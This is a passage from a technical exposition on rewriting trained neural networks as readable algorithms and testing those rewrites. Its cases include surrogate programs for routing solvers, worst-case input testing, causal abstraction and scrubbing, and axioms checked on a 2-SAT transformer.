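A network can also start training with the algorithm already built in. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) set the initial weights of an image classifier so that it exactly computed the scattering transform, a classical method for describing textures. The transform compares an image with wavelets (small wave patterns of various sizes and directions), records how strongly each one matches, repeats the process on the results and averages over the image. The researchers then trained the network on labelled images, with an optional penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values.

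On DTD, a collection of texture photographs, a classifier using the unchanged transform correctly classified 35.4% of test images. Further training raised this to 43.3% without the penalty and 40.8% with the strongest one. The same network trained from random starting weights reached only 34.1%. Starting from the known algorithm therefore helped training, and the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

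In return, the penalty kept the algorithm recognisable. At the strongest setting, the directions, frequencies and widths of the wavelets barely changed, while without the penalty they shifted substantially on three of the four datasets. The filters learned from random weights did not even average to zero, as a wavelet must.

The scattering transform is an exact rewrite of the network before training, but only an approximate one afterwards. Accuracy rose from 35.4% to 40.8%, so the trained network and the unchanged transform must classify at least 5% of the images differently. Training also allowed the network to mix information between colour channels, which the original transform treats separately.

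Staying close to the algorithm can also hurt performance when the algorithm suits the data badly. On photographs of materials, the least texture-like of the four datasets, a rival design that fixed the wavelets and trained other layers reached 51.4% using a tenth of the training data, while the best version of the network that started from the transform reached 40.7%.

Neither approach explains an already trained solver. A readable replacement may use a different method, as the two ways of finding a maximum show. Training the replacement to imitate the old solver would bring the two closer but produce only a surrogate.

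### Evolving programs that imitate a route planner

Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, build surrogates for the routing solvers POMO and LEHD. Their method, EPB, uses a language model to write and revise a bank of short programs. At each step of a route, every program scores the unvisited stops, and EPB converts the scores into probabilities. A neural network called the router then decides how much weight each program gets in the current situation. The surrogate's probability of choosing stop s is

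P(s) = sum over programs m of (weight of m) · (probability m gives to s)

The solver being imitated is the teacher. EPB fits the surrogate to it by repeating three steps:

1. Adjust the router so that the surrogate's probabilities move closer to the teacher's.
2. Find cases where a program with a large weight preferred a different stop from the teacher. The language model diagnoses these cases and rewrites the program.
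3. When progress stalls, add programs for cases that every existing program gets wrong, and remove programs that contribute almost nothing.

The three most demanding runs each took about 5,500 to 9,700 calls to the language model. Hiding the teacher's name from the model made little difference to route quality, so EPB does not depend on text about POMO or LEHD in the model's training data, though it may still draw on more general text about routing methods.

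One of the 14 programs for POMO scores each unvisited stop as

score = −(distance from here to the stop) + (1.5 + 2·progress) · (distance from the stop to its nearest unvisited neighbour)

where progress rises from 0 to 1 along the route. Suppose stop A is 0.10 away and has a neighbour at 0.02, while stop B is 0.20 away and its nearest neighbour is at 0.08. At the start, A scores −0.07 and B −0.08, so the program prefers A. Halfway through, A scores −0.05 and B scores 0, so it prefers B. The idea is to pick up isolated stops before returning to them becomes an expensive detour.

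### How closely the surrogate matches

Duan and colleagues measured how often the surrogate chooses the same next stop as the teacher, and how much longer its routes are. "Greedy" routes always take the most likely stop. "Search" builds or rebuilds many routes and keeps the best. The last two rows add a limit on how much each vehicle can carry.

| Teacher, 100 stops | Same next stop | Extra length, greedy | Extra length, search |
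|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 94.1% | 3.79% | 0.07% |
| LEHD | 94.7% | 2.57% | 0.34% |
| POMO with vehicle limits | 86.5% | 3.94% | 1.25% |
| LEHD with vehicle limits | 85.1% | 3.53% | 2.16% |

These results are much better than those of simpler surrogates. For POMO without vehicle limits, single programs written by coding agents based on GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 matched about 84% of choices. But many choices are easy. Going to the nearest unvisited stop matches about 83% of the decisions in the good routes that Duan and colleagues analysed.

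They also measured agreement along the teacher's route, so one mismatch could not cause others. The surrogate would probably reproduce few complete 100-stop routes if it ran on its own. The small gaps after search are also weak evidence of similar behaviour, because search can find routes of nearly equal length through different choices.

The surrogate behaves differently from POMO on larger problems. Both were trained on problems with 100 stops, but with 500 stops the surrogate's greedy routes are 14.6% shorter than POMO's. This is a defect in an explanation of POMO, because the surrogate doesn't reproduce POMO's difficulty with large problems.

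Askari and colleagues found that POMO sweeps steadily in one direction of rotation, which raises a similar doubt. None of the published summaries of the 14 POMO programs includes a term for this. The router might supply some of the behaviour, or the surrogate might match most individual choices without it. Either way, someone who read only the programs would not learn about POMO's most distinctive behaviour.

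### Whether the programs explain the teacher

Duan and colleagues tested the programs' influence by removing the one with the most weight at a given step. On POMO's routes without vehicle limits, this changed the surrogate's next stop 94% of the time, while removing another program at random changed it 0.6% of the time. The programs therefore explain the surrogate's choices.

To test whether the teacher decides for the same reasons as the surrogate, the researchers changed the maps in cases where the two had initially agreed. For instance, they moved an isolated stop closer to its neighbour and compared the effect with moving it equally far in the opposite direction. For three ideas (isolation, position near the edge of the map, and position on the way back to the depot), the teacher's preference shifted as predicted in 76% to 84% of cases. For a fourth, the amount of demand around a customer,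 the surrogate responded as predicted in 97% of cases but the teacher in only 56%. A rule can therefore be important in the surrogate but have little to do with the teacher's decision.

The router also limits readability. It is still a neural network, and the weights it assigns to the programs affect every decision, so someone who has read all the programs still doesn't know when each will dominate. In an experiment with a fixed set of programs, reducing the router from two layers to one raised the extra length of greedy routes from 10% to 16%.

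The programs can be short. In a version that restricted their complexity, eight programs totaling 51 statements replaced 16 totaling 537. For POMO, the extra length after search rose from 0.03% to 0.58%. The statement counts exclude the router, so the complete surrogate is much longer.

Readable code is still useful for making improvements. On maps whose stops lie in a narrow diagonal band, the surrogate's greedy routes were 24% longer than those of LKH, a strong hand-built solver. The programs all favoured nearby stops, so they left few for the return journey. Duan and colleagues added rules for travelling out along one side and back along the other, which reduced the gap to 7%. This improvement does not depend on whether POMO uses any of the original rules.

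### Features inside routing solvers

Other researchers look inside routing solvers for features, which are directions in the internal states that track recognisable properties. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on states from 100,000 routing problems. This second network describes each state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The researchers then plotted where each entry was active on sample maps. Some entries were active at stops on the outer boundary, some at dense clusters, and others at stops on one side of a dividing line.

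These features resemble ideas in the EPB programs, several of which use distance from the centre or isolation. But a feature is only a variable, and an algorithm also needs rules for computing its variables and using them to choose the next stop. A solver that marks boundary stops might visit them first, leave them until last, or use them to keep the route in a sensible order around the map, and these methods could produce very different routes. Narad and colleagues call their analysis mainly correlational and propose future work to trace how the features affect decisions.

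Askari and colleagues went further by changing LEHD's states. They first trained linear probes, which make predictions from weighted sums of a network's states. The probes identified the stop that LEHD would choose two steps ahead with about 80% accuracy and retained some predictive power up to four or five steps ahead. The researchers then took the route that would follow from LEHD's second-choice stop and strengthened the signals for later stops on that route. This shifted LEHD's output towards the second-choice stop, while random changes had little effect.

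They also replaced the state of the starting stop with that of another stop. When the other stop lay in nearly the opposite direction, LEHD tended to visit the remaining stops in reverse order, while POMO's order hardly changed. The experiments support the claims that LEHD uses information about upcoming stops and takes account of where the route must end.

A programmer would still have many decisions to make before coding "look ahead and remember the start", because the description does not specify which future routes LEHD considers, how it compares them, or how much weight it gives to the return trip. *Beyond Solving* (2026) uses the internal states of routing solvers to predict which operational changes would help most. Its results also show that the states contain useful information, but they do not supply the solver's procedure.

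### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the network, the available access and the intended claim:

| Available material | Suitable method | What the result can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network with few distinct states | MIPS | Its outputs and, if the clusters are clean, its steps |
| Small transformer trained on a formal task | Decompiling to RASP | Its own computation |
| Freedom to train a new network | Discrete Transformer, or training from a known algorithm | The new network |
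| A trained solver's decision probabilities | EPB | Its decisions on similar problems |
| A trained solver's internal states | Sparse autoencoders and probes | Information it may use |

For tasks with a small fixed memory, a differentiable finite-state transducer is another design that researchers can convert into an explicit machine after training.

NeuroSAT fits none of the first three rows. Its large, continuously varying states make a finite-state description unlikely, and a redesigned network would no longer be NeuroSAT. An EPB-style surrogate is more realistic. A language model could evolve rules for choosing which variables to flip, such as "flip a variable with support 0 in an unsatisfied clause". These rules would depend on the formula and the current assignment, and would replace the measured flip frequencies in Textbook NeuroSAT.

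Even a good match would not show whether NeuroSAT computes support itself. Feature studies could then suggest where in its states to look for the quantities the rules use.

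## Testing the rewrite on inputs

The easiest way to check a rewrite, whichever method produced it, is to measure how closely its outputs match the network's. This requires querying the network but not access to its weights. How much we can learn from the result depends mostly on which inputs we test.

### Choosing the inputs

Testers should use inputs that nobody has used to train the network, fit the rewrite's constants or correct its mistakes. If an author patches cases where the rewrite disagreed with the network, they need new inputs to find out whether the patch helps on other cases. Testers should also record the network's answer and the rewrite's answer for every input, because average accuracies do not show whether the two fail on the same problems.

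Some inputs should be larger than those in training. For example, only a test with 500 stops revealed that POMO and its surrogate scale differently. Others should come from a different distribution, such as clustered maps for a solver trained on scattered points. Testers should also write edge cases that a random generator rarely produces, such as a map with all its stops on one line. They should report agreement separately for each group, because a large group of easy inputs can hide failures in a small one.

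### What a clean result supports

Suppose a network and its rewrite disagree on a share p of the inputs from some distribution. The chance that n independent tests from that distribution all miss the disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.003 and n = 1,000, this is about 5%, so if 1,000 tests find no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%. In general, the 95% bound is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests.

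A similar calculation works when the answers are numbers and we measure the gap between the solver's answer and the rewrite's. If we test 59 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that the largest gap we find is at least as large as the gap on 95% of all inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the formula behind this result.

These bounds hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. They also allow for rare failures, which no number of tests can rule out in general. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), it is simple to check that two networks agree on all but a billionth of inputs, but NP-hard to check that they agree on every input.

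### Long carries in the Neural GPU

Rare failures can follow a pattern, as Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. The Neural GPU is a recurrent network designed to learn arithmetic from examples. The trained networks got over 99% of random additions completely right, even with numbers much longer than those in training. Schoolbook addition, if proposed as a rewrite, would therefore have matched the networks on almost all random additions.

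But the networks typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places. In the binary sum 0111 + 0001 = 1000, the carry travels three places. With random binary numbers, the chance that a carry travels k places is about 2⁻ᵏ, or one in a million for 20 places. A thousand random additions of 100-digit binary numbers have about 100,000 columns, so there is only about a 10% chance that they include a carry of 20 places. A tester who thinks about how addition works can write down such a case immediately.

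Networks trained on long carries in 20-digit numbers usually handled a carry of 20 digits but not one of 30. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and measured the carry length at which each version began to fail more than half the time. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the versions and at least 33 digits for another 5.5%, with a maximum of 112. A rewrite of one version, including its carry limit, could therefore be wrong for another with the same design and training.

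One network trained to multiply had an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers, but it got 38 of the 100 products of two single digits wrong when the researchers put long rows of zeros in front of the digits. People rarely think of leading zeros as a difficulty, so a tester relying on intuition could easily miss this failure.

### Searching for disagreements

A program can look for disagreements that people would not think of. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did this in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, where they turned recurrent networks that accept or reject strings of symbols into finite-state machines. Their method works as follows:

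1. Query the network on some strings and build the smallest machine that fits its answers.
2. Sort the network's internal states into a few groups, then follow the network and the machine through the same strings.
3. If their answers differ on a string, use it as a counterexample and build a better machine.
4. If two strings lead to the same group but to different states of the machine, find an ending that makes the machine accept one string and reject the other. Run the network on both extended strings. Either the machine is wrong about one of them, which gives a counterexample, or the group is too coarse and needs splitting.
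5. Repeat until no conflict remains or time runs out.

Every counterexample is real, because the network has processed the string. But the search can end too early if its groups are too coarse to reveal a difference, so Weiss and colleagues warn that a completed search does not guarantee equivalence.

Researchers tested the method on two networks that recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters and that classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Within 400 seconds, the method's search for counterexamples produced machines that handled parentheses nested eight deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With random sampling instead, the machines handled nesting only two and three deep, and agreed with the networks on 87% and 94% of the strings. Random strings rarely contain deeply nested parentheses that balance.

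The search also exposed mistakes in the networks. One had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, so the obvious rule for email addresses was not a faithful rewrite of the network. But the method did not find a better rewrite. Its last complete machine had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

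Researchers have since applied worst-case tests to circuits, which are subsets of a network's components meant to account for its behaviour on one task. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested a published circuit from the language model GPT-2 small. The circuit's task is to complete sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" with the right name. They compared the circuit's next-word probabilities with the full model's, using a measure that is 0 when the two match. Over a million test pairs, the gap averaged 5.15 and reached at most 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit matter in romantic contexts. The million pairs came from combining 1,000 sentences with 1,000 others, so the researchers count them as only 1,000 independent samples when they calculate confidence.

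A circuit for completing a range of years did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the full model's.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) checked circuits from image classifiers against every small change to an image. Circuits selected by testing sample images stayed close to the full network under all of these changes in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Selecting circuits with a verification program raised this to 100%, but took an average of 3 to 50 minutes per circuit instead of less than a second.

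### Reproducing the network's mistakes

The inputs that a network gets wrong are the most useful for telling candidate rewrites apart, and *Beyond accuracy* (2020) makes the same point about comparing image classifiers with people. A rewrite that corrects the network's mistakes also cannot predict when the network will fail.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) gives pseudocode for a small transformer that calculates each digit of a sum separately. In 445 + 555, the carry from the last column has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9. The network did poorly on sums like this, and the pseudocode cannot handle them either. A programmer could easily fix the pseudocode, but it would then describe the network less accurately. The fixed version might suit the more accurate networks in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), which do pass carries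 through such columns.

To measure whether two solvers fail on the same inputs, researchers use error consistency, written κ:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of inputs on which both solvers are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is the share we would see if their errors were independent. For accuracies a and b, the expected share is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Two independent solvers with 95% accuracy would match on 90.5% of inputs, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. Craven and Shavlik's decision tree for DNA promoters agreed with its network on 85.7% of examples, but κ is only about 0.27. For their voting task, κ is about 0.74.

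According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025), a κ of 0.27 between two equally accurate solvers is what we would see if one copied 27% of its results from the other and produced the rest independently. The paper also describes several weaknesses. κ is 0 whenever one solver is always right and the other is not, and it cannot be high when their accuracies are far apart. Estimates of κ are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide even after 400 trials, and wider if errors are rare. κ counts two different wrong answers as a match, so testers should also compare the answers themselves.

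A more precise comparison needs many inputs on which the network fails. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) shows how to make them by editing problems so that the right answer is still provably known. If an assignment satisfies a formula, they can add or delete literals as long as every clause keeps one that is true under that assignment. For example, making x₁ false and x₂ and x₃ true satisfies (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃), and still does after they delete x₂. In an unsatisfiable formula, they can delete any literals as long as no clause becomes empty. For routes, they can insert a new stop between two neighbours on the best route if inserting it between any other pair of stops would add a longer detour.

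Edits chosen by a search to increase the network's error as much as possible lowered NeuroSAT's accuracy from 89% to 50%, while random edits lowered it only to 86%. Changing 0.2% of the literals in satisfiable formulas was enough to make NeuroSAT miss more than half of those formulas.

A tester could run a rewrite on the original formulas, edited ones that NeuroSAT fails on, and randomly edited ones that NeuroSAT still solves. A faithful rewrite should fail on the same formulas as the network and solve the others. WalkSAT has no obvious reason to fail after such small edits, so this would be a demanding test of the claim that NeuroSAT runs a variant of WalkSAT. No one has published such a test for Textbook NeuroSAT.

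### A network that almost always returns 0

The trading firm Jane Street built a neural network, released it with all its weights, and challenged readers to work out what it does. The network takes up to 55 characters of text and returns 0 for almost every input, including the example provided, "vegetable dog". Ordinary output tests are therefore almost useless here, because the program "return 0" passes practically any random test.

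Jane Street's account follows a student named Alex, who noticed that all the weights were whole numbers and concluded that someone had designed the network by hand. The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 stored values. For a number v and a stored value t, they compute

relu(v − t − 1) − 2·relu(v − t) + relu(v − t + 1)

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals t and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all 16 numbers match.

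Alex then tried to calculate which text would produce a match. Merging redundant neurons reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but an integer-programming solver still did not finish. A SAT solver got stuck with 20,000 variables left. Alex reasoned that the designer must have chosen a function that was hard to reverse. The layer widths also followed a repeating pattern, which suggested a hash function, a procedure that scrambles a text into a number of fixed length.

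So Alex ran the same texts through the network and several common hash functions, and compared the hashes with the numbers reaching the second-to-last layer. Only MD5, which produces 16-byte hashes, matched. Alex then searched pairs of English words for a text with the stored hash. The first list, of 10,000 words, was too short, so Alex switched to a longer one. The answer was "bitter lesson", according to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), another write-up of the puzzle.

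There are 2¹²⁸ possible MD5 hashes, so the hash of a random text has almost no chance of matching the stored one. A billion random tests would almost certainly find no disagreement between the network and the program "return 0". The resulting bound on the disagreement rate, three in a billion, would be correct, but the program would still leave out everything the network computes before its final check.

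MD5 is not an exact description of the network either. Alex noticed that the network produces the wrong hash for texts of 32 characters (256 bits) or more, an error Jane Street had not known about. MD5 uses the length of the text in bits, split into bytes that can each hold a value up to 255. A text of 48 characters has 384 bits. Since 384 = 128 + 1·256, the length should be stored as 128, 1, 0, 0, but the network stores 384, 0, 0, 0. Alex traced the error through the network and worked out how to modify MD5 to reproduce it.

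Pairs of English words rarely reach 32 characters, so testing only those would probably miss the bug. Random texts of 55 characters would expose it immediately, but only if the tester compared the hashes, because the final answer is almost always 0 with or without the bug. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* states that the network computes MD5, and it reports checking the network's final output on five phrases. All five are shorter than 32 characters, and a program that always returns 0 would give the right answer on four of them.

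## Testing the rewrite's steps inside the network

Output tests could not distinguish "return 0" from MD5, because the difference was in the middle of Jane Street's network. Testing the internal states can find such differences, but it requires full access to the network and a claim about which part of its state corresponds to each variable in the rewrite.

### Why finding a quantity is not enough

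Suppose a network receives three numbers a, b and c and returns their sum, and someone proposes this rewrite:

```
s := a + b
return s + c
```

A natural first check is to train a linear probe on the network's internal states. If the probe predicts a + b perfectly, the state contains enough information to work out a + b, but the network may not have computed it. The same kind of probe would succeed on the raw input, with weights of 1, 1 and 0 on a, b and c, before the network has done anything. Probes for b + c and a − b would succeed there too.

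A state can also hold a quantity that has no effect on the answer, like the extra number g we added to the small recurrent network earlier. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) describes both problems. The evidence for the five concepts in NeuroSAT is mostly of this kind. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity and see how the output changes, if at all.

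### Copying a state from one run into another

An interchange intervention makes such a change using a state from another run. To test the rewrite above with the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6), we do the following:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the part of the state that supposedly holds a + b. It should stand for 9.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) up to the same point, where that part should stand for 3.
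3. Overwrite it with the recorded part and let the run finish.

The rewrite predicts 9 + 3 = 12. Other results would suggest other explanations:

| Output | A possible explanation |
|---|---|
| 12 | The copied part holds a + b, and the network adds c later |
| 6 | The network does not use the copied part |
| 9 | The copied part holds only a, or only b |
| 15 | The copied part already holds the complete sum |

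An output of 12 could also mean that the network adds b and c first. The copied part would then hold 5 + 6 = 11, and the network would return 1 + 11 = 12. The two orders give the same result here because each source number is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the original rewrite still predicts 12, but adding b and c first would give 1 + 14 = 15. A good test therefore includes pairs for which the rewrite and its plausible rivals predict different outputs.

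### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues developed a general framework for such tests in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They treat both the network and the rewrite as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. The rewrite above has five variables (a, b, c, s and the output), and the network has one for every neuron.

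The rewrite is a causal abstraction of the network if translating the network's state after an intervention gives the state that the rewrite reaches after the matching intervention. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this requirement alone does not locate the rewrite's variables in the network. A constructive abstraction locates them by assigning each variable its own non-overlapping group of neurons and a map from the group's activity to the variable's value. Some neurons may remain unassigned.

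Researchers usually test only the interventions they can produce by copying states from one run into another. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) requires the network and the rewrite to agree for every pair of base and source inputs. Real networks rarely do, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network gives the output the rewrite predicts.

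A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often change the coordinates of the state before copying part of it. Distributed alignment search finds these coordinates by gradient descent. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the state and adjusts it until the network's outputs after copying match the rewrite's predictions as closely as possible. Researchers then measure accuracy on new pairs of inputs. Because the rotation is chosen to maximise agreement with the rewrite, a high score may partly reflect the flexibility of the search.

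### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, swaps parts of the network's state between inputs. If the rewrite assigns two inputs the same value of s, swapping the parts that correspond to s should not affect the answer. In our example, (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) both have a + b = 3, so copying that part of the state from the second run into the first should leave the output at 6. If the part holds 2a + b instead, copying changes it from 4 to 3, and the output will probably change too.

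A part that the network ignores would pass this test on its own. A full test therefore also replaces every part that the rewrite treats as irrelevant with its state on a random input. If one of those parts does the real work, the answers will get worse. One common score compares the average error after all these replacements with the errors of the intact network and of random guessing:

recovered = (error of guessing − error after scrubbing) / (error of guessing − error of the network)

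It is 100% if the replacements do no harm and 0% if they leave the network no better than guessing.

### A puzzle with a known answer

It is usually impossible to check an interpretation against the truth, but a public challenge by the researcher Stephen Casper came close to allowing it. Casper trained a network to sort images of handwritten digits into two classes by a secret rule, and released it with an image of a 1 as a hint. The solvers found that the rule compares each image with the hint. They subtracted 0.5 from every pixel of the hint, multiplied the result by the image pixel by pixel, and added everything up. Images with totals between −17,305 and −7,762 belong to class 0. The rest belong to class 1, either because they resemble the hint (higher totals) or because they resemble its negative (lower totals).

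The solvers also described how the network applies this rule. Of the 200 neurons in one layer, 48 detect the hint, 31 detect its negative, and 121 do nothing useful. They tested this description by causal scrubbing, replacing the useless neurons' activity with activity from random images, and each detector's activity with its activity on another image where it should respond the same way. About 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same when all these changes were made at once.

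Casper confirmed that the solvers had found the rule used to make the training labels, but the network computes something slightly different. It agrees with the true rule on 95.6% of test images. The solvers' version of the rule matched 96.2% of the network's answers. Neither the confirmed rule nor the scrubbing test explains the remaining roughly 4%.

### Four axioms for a valid interpretation

Both kinds of test evaluate a rewrite by the network's final output, so they can miss a mismatch at an intermediate step. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network that computes 1/x, for positive x, at a step where the rewrite has x. Each value of x has exactly one value of 1/x, so copying the state from one run into another always has the effect expected under the rewrite. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing therefore both give the wrong rewrite a perfect score.

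Palumbo and colleagues propose to compare the intermediate states as well. They divide the network into a sequence of components and the rewrite into the same number of steps. Write Nᵢ(x) for the network's state after i components, Rᵢ(x) for the rewrite's state after i steps, and rᵢ for step i alone. Write restᵢ for the part of the network that comes after component i. A function αᵢ translates the network's state into the rewrite's terms, and γᵢ translates back. Their four axioms, for every i, are:

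1. Prefix equivalence. If the rewrite runs on its own from the start, it reaches the same state as the network: αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = Rᵢ(x).
2. Component equivalence. If the rewrite starts from the network's previous state, its next step gives the network's next state: αᵢ(Nᵢ(x)) = rᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x))).
3. Prefix replaceability. Replacing the first i components with the first i steps of the rewrite leaves the network's answer unchanged: N(x) = restᵢ(γᵢ(Rᵢ(x))).
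4. Component replaceability. Replacing only component i leaves the answer unchanged: N(x) = restᵢ(γᵢ(rᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Nᵢ₋₁(x))))).

Each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a stated distribution. Researchers estimate ε by counting violations on test inputs, which need no labels. In the 1/x example, the wrong rewrite fails prefix equivalence if we allow only linear translations, because no straight line meets the curve 1/x at more than two points. It passes again if α may compute 1/x itself.

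The prefix axioms are needed because an error of ε at each step can add up to as much as i·ε after i steps. Palumbo and colleagues also suggest two stricter axioms for future work. These would require a compiler to turn the rewrite into a network with the same architecture as the original, or even the same weights.

### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo and colleagues tested their axioms on a small transformer that solves 2-SAT, which is satisfiability with two literals per clause. Unlike general SAT, 2-SAT has well-known fast algorithms. They generated two million random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable, and used 60% for training. The network takes a formula as text and predicts the next symbol, "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable. It has two layers, with one attention head in the first, four in the second, and 512 hidden neurons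 in each layer. It classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

In the first layer, the second literal of each clause attends mostly to itself and the first literal. The second layer then attends mostly to these positions, so the first layer seems to collect each clause in one place. In the second layer, only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons noticeably affect the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Each responds strongly to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. The recovered algorithm, slightly simplified, is:

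```
read the text as a list of ten clauses
for each of the 32 possible assignments:
    check whether it satisfies every clause
for each of the 34 neurons:
    switch it on if its condition on these results holds
return "satisfiable" if any neuron is on
```

The network therefore tries every assignment and uses none of the fast algorithms. This is possible only because five variables have just 32 assignments.

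Palumbo and colleagues wrote the neurons' conditions in two ways. In the simpler one, a neuron switches on if any assignment from a short list satisfies the formula. The other uses a small decision tree, which can also keep the neuron off when certain assignments satisfy the formula. For example, one neuron's tree requires that TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF does not, where the letters give the values of the five variables in order.

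### The error at each step

They measured the following errors on new formulas. Each figure is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

| Axiom | Clauses | Neurons (trees) | Neurons (simple) | Answer (trees) | Answer (simple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 30.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
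| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The figure of 0.004% means that the clauses matched on all 80,000 test formulas. The match ignores the order of the two literals in a clause, which is reasonable because order doesn't affect satisfiability and has little effect on the second layer. But if order counts, the error rises to 85%.

The 18.2% error for the neurons is the share of formulas on which at least one of the 34 neurons is wrong. If the neurons' errors were independent, each tree would be wrong on only about 0.6% of formulas.

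The decision trees describe the neurons better than the simple conditions do, but they are worse at predicting the network's answer. The simple conditions together cover all 32 assignments, so any satisfiable formula switches on at least one neuron. An unsatisfiable formula switches on none, so this version is always right and disagrees with the network exactly when the network is wrong. In the tree version, no neuron switches on for a formula whose only solution is TFTFF, so the formula is wrongly classified as unsatisfiable. Comparing only final answers would therefore favor the simple conditions, even though they describe the neurons less well.

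The final "or" also simplifies the network, which adds up the neurons' activity and may need several moderately active neurons to answer "satisfiable". To make the "or" work, Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as on if its activity exceeds 0.5, but set an "on" neuron's activity to 2 when they translate back into the network. Without this boost, replacing the neurons with the trees changes up to 25% of the answers, and replacing them with the simple conditions changes up to 13.5%.

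The biggest gap is in the middle of the algorithm, where the rewrite describes what the neurons respond to but not how attention and the neurons' input weights check the assignments. Palumbo and colleagues show how a neuron could do this. An assignment fails if it violates any clause, so a neuron can start with a large positive value and receive a large negative contribution from each clause the assignment violates. The real neurons follow this pattern less closely, and it remains unclear why some assignments suppress them.

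To show the value of the prefix axioms, the researchers replaced 1% of the clauses in the rewrite with random ones, which left about 9.5% of formulas with at least one wrong clause. The component errors for the later steps did not change, because those tests start from the network's own states, but the prefix error of the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

They also applied the axioms to a published account of a transformer that adds modulo 113 using sines and cosines. At the middle step, the network and the account never matched when they rounded the values to one decimal place, but always matched when they treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on the final answer. The looser comparison supports the general method but not the claim that the network stores those exact sines and cosines.

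### Circuits in networks trained on classical algorithms

Researchers can also test which connections a computation needs. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, did this for message-passing networks trained to imitate classical graph algorithms. One network learned two rounds of the Bellman–Ford method, which finds shortest distances from a starting node. In each round, every node v updates its estimated distance:

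d(v) ← smallest value of d(u) + length(u, v) over all neighbours u

The network already takes the smallest message at each node, so it only has to learn the addition and pass the result on. Training also penalised large weights, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

To find the important connections, MINAR compares a normal run with a run on a corrupted graph, where all lengths are zero and the marking of the starting node is reversed. It gives each connection a score, approximately

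(change in the signal it carries) × (effect of a small change in the receiving neuron on the output)

and averages the scores over nodes and graphs. This is much faster than removing the connections one at a time. MINAR then builds a circuit from high-scoring connections, always adding complete paths from input to output so that the circuit can run on its own.

It selected 10 of the network's 18,240 connections, the smallest number that theory allows for this task. The circuit alone had a test error of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578, and removing it raised the error to about 21,871. The circuit is therefore sufficient and necessary. Its connections also match the steps of a known algorithm. The full network performed well on test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but these ten connections did not work on their own until about 3,000. Before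 that, the network needed a larger circuit, so good performance alone did not show that it had reached this simple form.

A second network learned shortest distances together with breadth-first search, which determines whether a node is reachable from the start. It classified every node in the test set correctly, and its circuit had 11 connections. But it does not carry out a separate search. It computes

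reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 · (internal value for the distance)

and treats nodes with a positive score as reachable. Unreachable nodes keep a very large starting distance, so their scores are negative. He and colleagues note that even a large test set with unfamiliar graphs did not reveal this shortcut. The formula suggests a test that would. On a graph with long enough edges, a reachable node should also get a negative score, and the network should wrongly call it unreachable.

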